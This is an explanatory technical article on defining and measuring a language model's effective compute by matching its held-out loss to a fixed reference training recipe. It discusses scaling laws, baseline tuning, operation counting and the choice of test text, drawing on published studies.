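# Measuring a model's effective compute by matching its loss to a reference training recipe

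## What effective compute is and how matching losses defines it

Effective compute measures how good a language model is in units of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A model's effective compute is the amount of compute that a fixed, known training method would have needed to produce a model that predicts text equally well. If a developer trains a model with new methods, and the fixed method would have needed ten times as much compute to match it, the model's effective compute is ten times the compute the developer used. Researchers use the measure to distinguish progress due to larger training runs from progress due to better methods. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used it in its safety policy to decide when a model needs new tests.

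### Training compute, loss and the curve that joins them

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For a network that uses all its parameters on every token, a simple approximation gives the training compute C in floating-point operations, or FLOP:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

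Held-out loss measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. An evaluator runs the model over the text, records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities. This average is also called the cross-entropy, and lower is better. A model that always gave the true next token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss (ten in this case), so some call the loss log-perplexity.

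Everything that decides how compute becomes a model belongs to the training recipe: the architecture, the optimizer that updates the parameters, the data, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, the rules for tuning, and the split of the budget between model size and data. If a developer keeps the recipe fixed and spends more compute on it, the held-out loss usually falls along a smooth curve. Most later work starts from the form that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022, often called the Chinchilla scaling law:

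L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The constant E is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches as model size and data grow without limit. It is above zero because no amount of compute can make the next word of a novel certain. The other two terms are the errors due to finite model size and finite data.

With a fixed budget, a larger model leaves room for fewer tokens, so there is a best split. Minimising L under the constraint C = 6ND gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and a model that meets it is compute-optimal. Putting the best N and D back into the formula leaves a curve in compute alone:

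L(C) = E + k·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α + β)

where k is a constant and γ is the scaling exponent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, takes 0.34 and 0.28 as central values for α and β. That makes γ about 0.15, so ten times more compute removes roughly 30 per cent of the loss above E.

All this holds for one recipe. Two developers can use the same compute and end up with models of very different ability because one had a better recipe. An example in Epoch AI's newsletter compares OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, with its gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025. The two took about the same training compute, so ranking them by compute alone would put them level, but the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

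### The definition

Choose one training recipe and freeze it. This is the reference recipe. Train a series of models with it at different amounts of compute, measure their held-out loss, and fit a curve L_ref(C) through the results. Now take some other model M, which cost C_M to train, and measure its loss L(M) on the same held-out data. The effective compute of M is the value C_eff that solves

L_ref(C_eff) = L(M)

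and its compute multiplier is

C_eff / C_M

The literature also calls this ratio the compute-equivalent gain. A model trained exactly by the reference recipe has a multiplier of one, up to noise and fitting error, and a worse recipe gives a multiplier below one. The equation has a single solution as long as the reference curve keeps falling and L(M) lies above the curve's irreducible loss. If a model's loss is below that level, its effective compute is undefined on this scale because the fitted curve never reaches a loss that low.

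When loss is plotted against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, the reference recipe and M's recipe each give a falling curve, and M's is lower if its recipe is better. The vertical gap between the curves is the improvement in loss at equal compute. Effective compute uses the horizontal gap. A horizontal line drawn right from M's point meets the reference curve at M's effective compute. The evaluator needs the whole reference curve but only one point on M's curve.

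A toy case with invented numbers, an irreducible loss of 2.00 and the 30 per cent rule from above:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss of the reference recipe |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 3.00 |
| 10²² | 2.70 |
| 10²³ | 2.49 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.34 |

Suppose model M was trained with 10²² FLOP and has a loss of 2.49. With the same compute, the reference recipe only gets down to 2.70, and it needs 10²³ FLOP to reach 2.49. So M has an effective compute of 10²³ FLOP and a multiplier of ten. Suppose also that M's predecessor was trained with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP and had a loss of 2.70, so its effective compute is 10²² FLOP and its multiplier is two. The ratio between the two models' effective compute, called the effective-compute step, is ten. A factor of two comes from the additional training compute and a factor of five from the better recipe.

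Effective compute is measured in FLOPs spent by the reference recipe. The same model can get a different figure with another reference recipe or other held-out text, so the figure means little unless it is reported with the recipe and text used.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than large language models. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied it to image classifiers. Their reference was AlexNet, a 2012 network whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of test images. They trained later architectures from scratch and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the data and half the operations per pass. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months over that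 period.

They also gave an early definition of effective compute, based on how much it would have cost to "scale up" the models of 2012 to the ability of the models of 2018 with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, and estimated that effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They called this part of their work speculative.

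The factor of 44 is the horizontal gap at the old model's level of performance, while effective compute uses the gap at the new model's level. The two gaps are equal only if the gain is the same at every scale, which it often isn't.

The factor of 44 also depends on details that have little to do with architecture. Hernandez and Brown point out that AlexNet had come within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its makers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. A smoother schedule for the learning rate (the size of each update) often raised the measured efficiency of the newer models by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful change in their final accuracy. The chosen level of performance can matter more than either. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), calculated that the compute needed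 to reach 60 per cent accuracy had been halving every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88 per cent had been halving every 0.67 months.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned the comparison into a general unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They wanted to compare techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a calculator. They measure the performance of a compute-optimal model trained with compute C, with and without the technique. They then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match the improved one. The gain is C′/C. If performance is measured by loss and the model without the technique is trained with the reference recipe, the gain is the compute multiplier. Davidson and colleagues note that the exact relation between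 compute and ability differs between model families, so the gain is always relative to a particular family.

They mostly derived lower bounds from published scores, without running experiments. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can call on a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times the training compute, so the gain was above 20. But they relied on whatever tests the original papers had used, and the estimates varied greatly between tests. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, they put the gain above 3,900 on following instructions and above 130 on some other language tests, but found no gain on many more. Using held-out loss on a fixed body of text prevents researchers from choosing a flattering test, though models with equal loss may not be equally capable.

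### One model measured, or a trend estimated

The term "effective compute" also refers to a different kind of number, estimated without training reference models. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), Anson Ho explains that if results depend heavily on the chosen level of performance, one can fit a statistical model to many published systems at once and in effect average over the levels. However, this method needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true.

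Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for language models. They gathered about 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023, with their losses on WikiText and Penn Treebank, collections of text that researchers have long used for testing. Then they fitted an augmented scaling law, which is the Chinchilla law with an allowance for the calendar year Y:

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

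N_eff = N·e^(g_N(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(g_D(Y − Y₀))

A parameter or training token in a later year is worth more than one in the base year Y₀. This worth grows at rate g_N for parameters and g_D for tokens. Effective compute is roughly 6 × N_eff × D_eff, so it grows at the rate g_N + g_D even if models and datasets stay the same size, and doubles every ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years. Most versions of the fit omit the irreducible loss, which could not be estimated reliably from the data. This omission reportedly made no practical difference to the doubling times.

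Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Their preferred model gave a halving time of 8.4 months in the March 2024 version of the paper (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3) and 6.1 months in the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year (90 per cent interval 3.3 to 11.3). In the NeurIPS version, the median across all the forms of the equation they tried was 7.5 months. Halving every 7.5 months for nine years reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000, which is their much-quoted estimate of what better methods contributed between 2014 and 2023. They estimated that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period.

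Ho and colleagues call the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation. They did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data, and their equation cannot distinguish better algorithms from better training text. When they looked directly at how much compute later models needed to match two older models, the halving times were longer, about 12 and 17 months. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) combined experiments with published estimates and could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales. They argue that most of the rest comes from improvements that grow with compute.

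Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic objection. The augmented law makes the quality of methods depend on the date alone, as if every laboratory had equally good methods in any given year. In fact some are ahead, and a laboratory that knows how good its methods are will take that into account when it decides how much to spend. Whitfill works this through for the data term, leaving out model size and irreducible loss. In logarithms the true relation is then

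ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

where ε is the unrecorded lead or lag of a laboratory's methods and the rate of progress is β_year/β. The regression cannot see ε. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the fit credits the data with what the methods did, β comes out too high and progress too slow. If better methods let a laboratory get by with less data, the error runs the other way. Both stories are plausible, and Whitfill does not claim to know which is true. In his simulations, which use the dataset sizes and dates of Ho and colleagues, a true rate of 45 per cent a year looked like 16.5 per cent when the correlation between ε and ln D was 0.5, and like 93 per cent when it was −0.5.

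Whitfill has one clue to the direction of the bias. Controlled experiments, in which the researchers kept the methods fixed, put β at about 0.37, while the fit by Ho and colleagues puts it near 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so the estimated rate might be about nine times too high. Because the rate is in an exponent, dividing it by nine would reduce the 22,000 to roughly 3. Whitfill calls the figure of nine a first pass, as the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. It would be unwise to adopt the smaller number, but an estimate that could be biased this much in either direction is a weak basis for a claim about any particular model. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho conceded that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", though he still thinks that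 methods improve several-fold each year.

Whitfill's remedy is to run experiments, and the definition by matched losses uses them to build the reference curve. Whoever builds the curve chooses how much compute each reference run gets and sets everything else in the recipe by fixed rules, so a hidden difference in methods cannot be mistaken for an effect of scale. Gundlach and colleagues took this approach when they trained two series of small models, one of transformers (the architecture behind almost all current language models) and one of LSTMs (the older design that transformers replaced). They fitted a curve to each series and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. The method requires a set of training runs and gives a figure for one model or recipe, not a rate of progress for the whole field. From here on, effective compute means this direct measurement against trained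 reference models.

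## Choosing and fixing the reference recipe

Effective compute is read off the reference curve, so any fault in the reference recipe affects the estimate. Small faults matter because loss falls slowly with compute. In the toy table above, a model with a loss one per cent below M's would have about 40 per cent more effective compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that, for real models whose loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute, a 2 per cent change in loss corresponds to a 40 per cent change in the compute estimate. A recipe is complete only if someone else who follows it gets the same losses to well within one per cent.

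### What to freeze

| Part of the recipe | What to write down | What goes wrong if it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The layers, and a rule for width and depth at every size | Models with equal parameter counts differ in loss and in operations per token |
| Optimizer | The algorithm and all its constants | A better optimizer moves the whole curve |
| Learning rate and batch size | Formulas that cover every model size, with warmup and decay | Settings that suit one size handicap another and bend the curve |
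| Training data | Exact version, mixture and shuffling | Other text gives another curve, and poor shuffling changes the best settings |
| Tokenizer | The exact vocabulary | The loss per token changes its meaning, and the output layer changes size |
| Context length | The length in training and in evaluation | Longer contexts lower the loss and add operations |
| Token-to-parameter rule | The ratio, and which parameters it refers to | Runs far from the best split have needlessly high losses |
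| Numerical precision | The number formats for weights, activations and optimizer | Rounding can raise the loss without changing the operation count |
| Operation count | The full formula | Small runs shift sideways relative to large ones |
| Point of measurement | The end of a completed run | Losses from the middle of a run are too high, by varying amounts |

Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, specify most of the recipe for a ladder, a series of models trained by the same rules at increasing sizes, in this case from 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Width and depth grow together, from 10 layers and 14 attention heads at 186 million parameters to 30 layers and 40 heads at 2.6 billion. Each batch, the text that the model processes between two updates, holds 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The learning rate rises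 during the first 2 per cent of steps (the warmup) and then decays to a tenth of its peak. The peak is a·(b + P)^(−d), where P is the number of non-embedding parameters. They fitted a, b and d to the five best learning rates at each size they searched, and relied on the formula for the largest models.

The specification should include the code and the data, because even a full list of settings can miss something. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found an example in the code behind Sophia, an optimizer whose inventors claimed a twofold speed-up over an older method. The inventors had properly tuned the older method's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate for that method much lower than it should have been. In Wen and colleagues' own setup, Sophia had no significant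 advantage for models below 0.5 billion parameters. A written description of the recipe would probably not have shown the shuffling fault.

People also copy the token-to-parameter rule too easily. Twenty tokens per parameter is the usual summary of the Chinchilla result, but the best ratio depends on the rest of the recipe. Qiu and colleagues found a best ratio of 9.6 tokens per parameter with the Adam optimizer and 7.4 with Muon, a newer optimizer, on the same text.

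*Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) measured how much choices like these can change a fitted scaling law. The team trained 22 models with up to 2 billion parameters, some very wide and some very deep, and estimated the exponent at which the best model size grows with compute. One fitting method gave 0.46 when applied to all checkpoints of the main runs. Halving the learning rate raised the estimate to 0.51, and letting the learning rate decay to zero before each measurement raised it to 0.60. Using only the checkpoints after 120 billion tokens gave 0.80. A second fitting method varied less, from 0.67 to 0.75, but most of the first method's estimates fall outside that range.

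### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

In the best-known failure to fix a recipe, two careful teams disagreed about how to split a growing compute budget between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that it grows as C^0.50. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's law gives 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann's gives 3.2 times as many of each. Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, which had too many parameters for their data if Hoffmann's law is right.

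Hoffmann's team suspected the learning rate, because Kaplan's team had not matched its decay to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by rebuilding Kaplan's setup and correcting it step by step. They used 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and more than 900 training runs. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a public collection of web text:

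| Setup | Exponent for model size | Range of the best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, rebuilt | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer included in the operation count | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings tuned by model size, no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The first value is above 0.73 because Kaplan's team had already corrected that number for batch size. Their uncorrected exponent was 0.88.

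The largest single change came from counting the output layer's compute. A language model has an embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and an output layer, which turns the final list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left out both. Looking up a row in the table takes almost no compute, but the output layer is a full matrix multiplication. It accounts for 94 per cent of the parameters used in arithmetic in Porian and colleagues' smallest model and 8 per cent in their largest, so leaving it out greatly understated the compute of small models but hardly changed the figure for large ones.

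The warmup in Kaplan's setup lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. At small budgets the best number of training tokens was below that or close to it, so small models had to train too long to finish the warmup. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters. Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run then changed the exponent by only 0.03, although Hoffmann had attributed the gap to the decay. Most of the remaining gap was due to the batch size. Kaplan's batches held about half a million tokens at every scale, which left small compute-optimal models with only a few hundred updates. Once Porian and colleagues had tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one of the optimizer's averaging constants for each model size, they got Hoffmann's exponent almost exactly.

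Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar answer with very little training. They took Hoffmann's fitted law, worked out what it implies when embedding parameters are excluded, and simulated 20 models in Kaplan's size range. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. As a check, they trained five models, all below 5 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 with total parameters and 0.74 without embeddings. Pearce and Song call the exclusion of embeddings from the parameter count, combined with small scale, the primary cause of the discrepancy. The parameter count is also the largest item in Porian and colleagues' sequence, at 0.13 of a total of 0.34, but warmup, which Pearce and Song did not identify, accounts for another 0.10.

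Effective compute depends on the relation between compute and loss, which also changed. Kaplan's team reported that loss falls as C^(−0.057). Hoffmann's law implies that the loss above the irreducible level falls with an exponent between −0.155 and −0.178. When Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's formula, which has no irreducible loss, to their simulated small models, they got exponents of −0.066 to −0.069. So two curves that look incompatible can describe roughly the same models. Pearce and Song advise researchers to report total parameters and total compute and to include an irreducible loss in the fit.

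A plausible loss curve is poor evidence that a reference recipe is sound. Porian and colleagues found that the long warmup and the poor settings each raised the loss of small models by up to 0.5 per token, while leaving out the output layer undercounted the compute those models used. These effects on loss and compute almost cancelled, so the rebuilt Kaplan setup and the fully corrected one nearly coincide on a plot of loss against compute, although they imply very different optimal model sizes.

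Learning-rate decay, by contrast, has little effect on the best split, but it lowers the loss, and by more as compute grows. A constant learning rate was good enough for Porian and colleagues' question, but in a reference recipe it would leave the loss curve too high, especially at large compute budgets.

### Tuning the baseline

A badly tuned reference recipe has higher losses, so it needs more compute to match any given model's loss, and the model's effective compute comes out too high. In the toy example, the reference recipe needed 10²³ FLOP to reach M's loss. If better settings would have cut that to 5 × 10²² FLOP, bad tuning has doubled M's multiplier from five to ten. M itself doesn't have to be well tuned, because its effective compute describes the model that the developer actually trained.

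If poor tuning doubled the compute the reference recipe needed to reach any given loss, it would double every multiplier but leave the ratio between two models' multipliers unchanged. However, Porian and colleagues found that bad settings hurt small models much more than large ones, which makes the reference curve too steep. The multipliers are then too high at the lower end of the ladder. They can be too low beyond the largest reference run, because the extrapolated curve falls too fast and reaches a strong model's loss at too little compute.

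Research on optimizers shows how large the error can be. AdamW has long been the standard, and the inventors of many newer optimizers claim theirs reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times faster, in one case three times. Wen and colleagues compared ten of these with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time and kept the change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change helped. They did this full search for six combinations of model size and data, re-tuned only the sensitive settings for six more, and fitted formulas to predict the best settings at 1.2 billion parameters. To check the formulas, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best one found.

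To measure each optimizer's speed-up over AdamW, they fitted AdamW's loss as a function of training tokens at each model size and calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the other optimizer's loss. The speed-up is that number divided by the tokens the other optimizer had used, so it is a compute multiplier at constant model size. No optimizer's speed-up exceeded about 1.4. For the best optimizers, it fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, where they no longer improved benchmark results.

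The baseline accounted for much of the difference from the original claims. Several of the earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3, and Wen and colleagues showed that tuning the learning rate alone made that recipe up to twice as fast for a model of 100 million parameters, which is as large as the speedup usually claimed for a new optimizer. The inventors of Soap, one of the new optimizers, had tuned their baseline separately, and their smaller claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

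Qiu and colleagues dispute that the advantage over AdamW shrinks with scale. They tuned each optimizer at 190 million parameters, then used fixed rules to adjust the learning rate and the weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters) for larger models. Muon, Soap and a related method, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times faster than AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the settings were the same at every size, the advantage disappeared as the models grew. But Qiu and colleagues also trained on different text from Wen and colleagues, with much smaller batches, so better rules may not explain the whole disagreement. Ferbach and colleagues report a new optimizer that is up to 1.4 times as efficient as tuned AdamW, with gains that persist or increase as models grow to 2.6 billion parameters.

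A reference recipe only has to be stable and reproducible, so AdamW is a reasonable choice even if a better optimizer exists. A bad learning rate can cancel or outweigh the whole gain from a better optimizer, so the rules that set the learning rate, batch size and weight decay at each scale deserve at least as much attention as the choice of optimizer.

Checking whether the loss curve extrapolates also tests the settings, and it takes little compute. Porian and colleagues found that a curve with an irreducible loss fitted and extrapolated well after they had tuned the settings, but extrapolated poorly in their other experiments. They take a predictable trend as a sign of good settings. They also trained one larger model, with 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the trend. The search for settings used 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, somewhat more than one of their ladders with a constant learning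 rate (1.5 × 10²⁰) and less than one with decay (3.0 × 10²⁰). They write that, in hindsight, a search with less than a tenth of that compute would have given similar settings.

### Counting the operations

The approximation 6ND does not specify whether N includes the embedding table and the output layer. In the ladder by Ferbach and colleagues, the model with 186 million parameters has about 45 million in each of these and 96 million elsewhere. At 20 tokens per parameter, it trains on 3.7 billion tokens. Its training compute is 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP without either, 3.2 × 10¹⁸ with the output layer and 4.2 × 10¹⁸ with both. Ferbach and colleagues include only the output layer when they calculate compute, but count all parameters when they set the number of tokens. For their largest model, leaving out the output layer or adding the embedding table changes the compute by only about 5 per cent. Because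 the difference is not the same factor at every size, the choice of what to count changes the slope of the curve of loss against compute instead of only rescaling the compute axis.

6ND leaves out attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Porian and colleagues add it by replacing N with N + ndl, where n is the context length, d the width and l the number of layers. For their models, with contexts of 2,048 tokens, this adds 10 to 21 per cent to the compute estimate. The extra term is proportional to the context length, so for their largest model it would rise from 10 to about 41 per cent at 8,192 tokens. They also believe that Hoffmann's team and the Chinese developer DeepSeek counted twice as much attention compute as they should have, because they ignored that each token attends only to earlier ones. McLeish and colleagues, whose models had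 unusual shapes, found 6ND too inaccurate and wrote their own function to count compute.

Compute counts usually leave out the optimizer's own arithmetic. Qiu and colleagues omit it, and Wen and colleagues compare numbers of tokens, on the grounds that good code keeps the extra work of the newer optimizers below 10 per cent. Ignoring that much work is acceptable when the speed-up is 1.4×, but the extra work could cancel most of a 1.1× speed-up.

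All of this concerns the reference models. The measured model's own training compute affects only its multiplier, which settles most of the hard cases.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so their training compute is usually counted as 6 × active parameters × tokens. The open project Marin used 10²³ FLOP to train such a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). By the usual count, that is about a trillion tokens. Counting all 129 billion parameters would give eight times the compute and an eighth of the multiplier, but the same effective compute. A dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, is a simpler reference because there is no number of experts to specify at each scale.

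An 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation each count as one FLOP, though chips can do the 8-bit one faster. A developer who switches to 8 bits and accepts a slightly higher loss may therefore save money but get a lower multiplier. Because a multiplier in FLOP doesn't measure savings in money or time, anyone who wants those figures should report them separately.

In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, its teacher. Suppose a student trained with 10²² FLOP has an effective compute of 10²³ FLOP, and training its teacher took 10²⁴ FLOP. The student's multiplier is ten if we count only its own training compute, and about 0.1 if we add the teacher's. The first number is useful to someone who already has the teacher, and the second to someone who wants to know how much compute it took to produce the student from scratch. If the teacher has many students, adding all of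 its compute to each student's total counts the same operations many times. The student's effective compute is 10²³ FLOP whether or not we count the teacher's compute, so defining it does not require the teacher's compute.

Synthetic data, text written by another model for use in training, also takes compute that the training run's total leaves out. At about two operations per parameter for each token, generating a trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model would take 2 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the compute of Marin's whole training run. A developer who publishes a multiplier should state whether it includes this kind of compute. The reference recipe should avoid both distillation and synthetic data, since otherwise the reference curve's horizontal axis would understate the compute used.

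### Which recipe to use

An old public recipe, such as that of GPT-3 or Chinchilla, is well known and won't change. But Wen and colleagues found that GPT-3's published settings can waste half the compute in a small model, and correcting them would create a new recipe. The data is often a bigger problem. DeepMind never released Chinchilla's training text, so Porian and colleagues had to use similar public text. Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, two older open ladders, were trained on the Pile, which McLeish and colleagues note is no longer available because of copyright. And the further a recipe lags behind current models, the more likely it is that their losses will fall far below that of its largest run, or even below its irreducible loss.

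Several groups have released ladders that others could rebuild or extend. *Gemstones* includes more than 4,000 checkpoints, the fitting code and the training logs. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) provides baselines at several model and data scales, because the ranking of two datasets or methods may change with scale. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) adds a Marin ladder from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP with all its checkpoints, code and logs. Marin followed in 2026 with Delphi, a larger suite aimed at compute-optimal training. Delphi also includes runs far from the usual split between parameters and tokens, which are useful for checking where the best split lies. For example, Marin Community's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026) describes a checkpoint trained on only about one token per parameter.

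Marin has also gone further than most in testing its forecasts. Before training the mixture-of-experts model, the team published a prediction that its loss would be 2.252, and Liang reports that the finished model reached a lower loss. That is good for the model, but it would still be an error if the forecast served as a reference curve, and an error of even one per cent could matter a great deal. Outsiders can see the error only because the team published its prediction in advance.

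Delphi's training text is mostly English web pages, with no multilingual coverage, so using it as the reference could give a misleading figure for a model trained mainly on code or on other languages. Most of the reference models in these open recipes are also far smaller than frontier models. Rebuilding a small ladder takes relatively little compute, though. Porian and colleagues' experiments took 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, or 22,300 hours on A100 chips, about 3 per cent of the compute in Marin's one large run.

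A laboratory's own previous recipe is convenient for tracking progress internally. It is the closest match to the laboratory's new models, probably with similar data and the same tokenizer, and the laboratory has already paid for many of the runs. But outsiders cannot rerun it or see how well the laboratory tuned it, and a twofold error in the baseline would look like a twofold improvement in the new model. The laboratory would also have to keep the old code and data working as its other systems change.

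A current open recipe is the better choice for a figure that outsiders are supposed to rely on, even if it is somewhat less similar to the models being measured. A laboratory can still use its own recipe for daily work, as long as it also measures a few of its models against the open one and publishes both results.

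## Choosing the held-out data on which losses are matched

A model's effective compute depends on the text used to measure its loss. A model trained mostly on code predicts code well and novels badly, so its effective compute is much higher on code than on novels.

The table below adds a second test text to the earlier toy curve. All the numbers are invented.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reference loss on prose | Reference loss on code |
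|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 3.00 | 1.300 |
| 10²² | 2.70 | 1.150 |
| 10²³ | 2.49 | 1.045 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.34 | 0.972 |

Suppose a developer spends 10²² FLOP training a model Q, mostly on code, and Q has a loss of 3.00 on prose and 1.045 on code. Its effective compute is 10²¹ FLOP on prose and 10²³ FLOP on code, so its multiplier is 0.1 on prose and 10 on code. Both multipliers are correct, because the reference recipe would need 100 times as much compute to match Q on code as on prose.

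The same happens with real models. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained one model with 417 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and another of the same size on a version of the Pile without copyrighted material. On FineWeb-Edu text, the FineWeb-Edu model had a loss of 2.90 and the Pile model 3.32. On Pile text, their losses were 3.89 and 2.75 respectively. Both models took about the same compute to train, so which one has the higher multiplier depends on the test text. Averaging over more text doesn't remove this dependence. The Pile model had the lower average loss across five collections (3.41 against 3.58), but the FineWeb-Edu model had the lower loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions (4.04 against 4.68).

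### How losses on different texts are related

Losses on two texts usually move together in a regular way, which researchers call loss-to-loss scaling. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models, 88 on each of six corpora, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They paired models that had the same size and the same number of training tokens but different corpora, and measured each model's loss on its own corpus. The two losses followed a shifted power law:

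L₁ = K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses from separate scaling-law fits on the two corpora, so only K and κ remain to be fitted. From FineWeb-Edu to StarCoder, a corpus of code, K is 0.63, κ is 1.10, and the irreducible losses are 1.97 and 0.85 respectively. When a FineWeb-Edu model reaches a loss of 2.97, its counterpart trained on code should therefore reach 1.48 on code. When the FineWeb-Edu model reaches 2.47, its counterpart should reach 1.14. Across all pairs of corpora, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from 0.55 to 1.72. The curves also predicted the losses of models trained with 20 times the largest budget used in the fit.

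A curve of the same form relates a model's loss on the kind of text it was trained on to its loss on another kind. E₁ is then the lowest loss on the second text that training on the first corpus can reach. This floor can be well above what other training data would allow. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the likely continuation of a short passage, Brandfonbrener and colleagues estimated a floor for the correct answer of 2.12 after training on FineWeb-Edu and 2.48 after training on StarCoder. If the reference recipe used StarCoder, a good web-text model could go below 2.48, and its effective compute on that text would be undefined because no amount of compute would let the recipe match its loss. They also found that as models trained on prose get better at prose, their gains on code diminish.

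This single-model relation shows when the choice of test text matters. Suppose the reference models' losses on two texts A and B follow the curve L_B = g(L_A). If M lies on this curve and its effective compute on A is C, then M has the same loss on A as a reference model trained with C. Because g determines the loss on B from the loss on A, the two models also have the same loss on B, so M's effective compute on B is also C. If M lies off the curve, the two effective compute values differ.

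Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing one part of the training setup at a time, to see what moves a model off the curve. Changing the training data moved the curve a long way. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, moved it only slightly, and so did most changes of tokenizer once they had converted the losses to a common scale, bits per byte. Model size, context length and optimizer settings made almost no difference. The main exception was a group of models from another team that fell off the expected curve, possibly because those models shared weights between the embedding table and the output layer.

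Even a slight difference between architectures can be too large to ignore when measuring effective compute. After training on FineWeb-Edu, the Mamba and transformer models both had a loss of 2.90 on FineWeb-Edu text, but on Pile text Mamba's loss was 4.02 and the transformer's was 3.89. That gap of 0.13 is larger than the 0.09 gap between transformers with 365 and 417 million parameters.

If a developer changes the architecture or the optimizer but trains on the reference corpus, most sensible test texts should give similar multipliers. If the developer changes the training data, the multipliers can differ greatly between test texts. The shifted power law does not solve this problem, because its constants have to be refitted for each training corpus.

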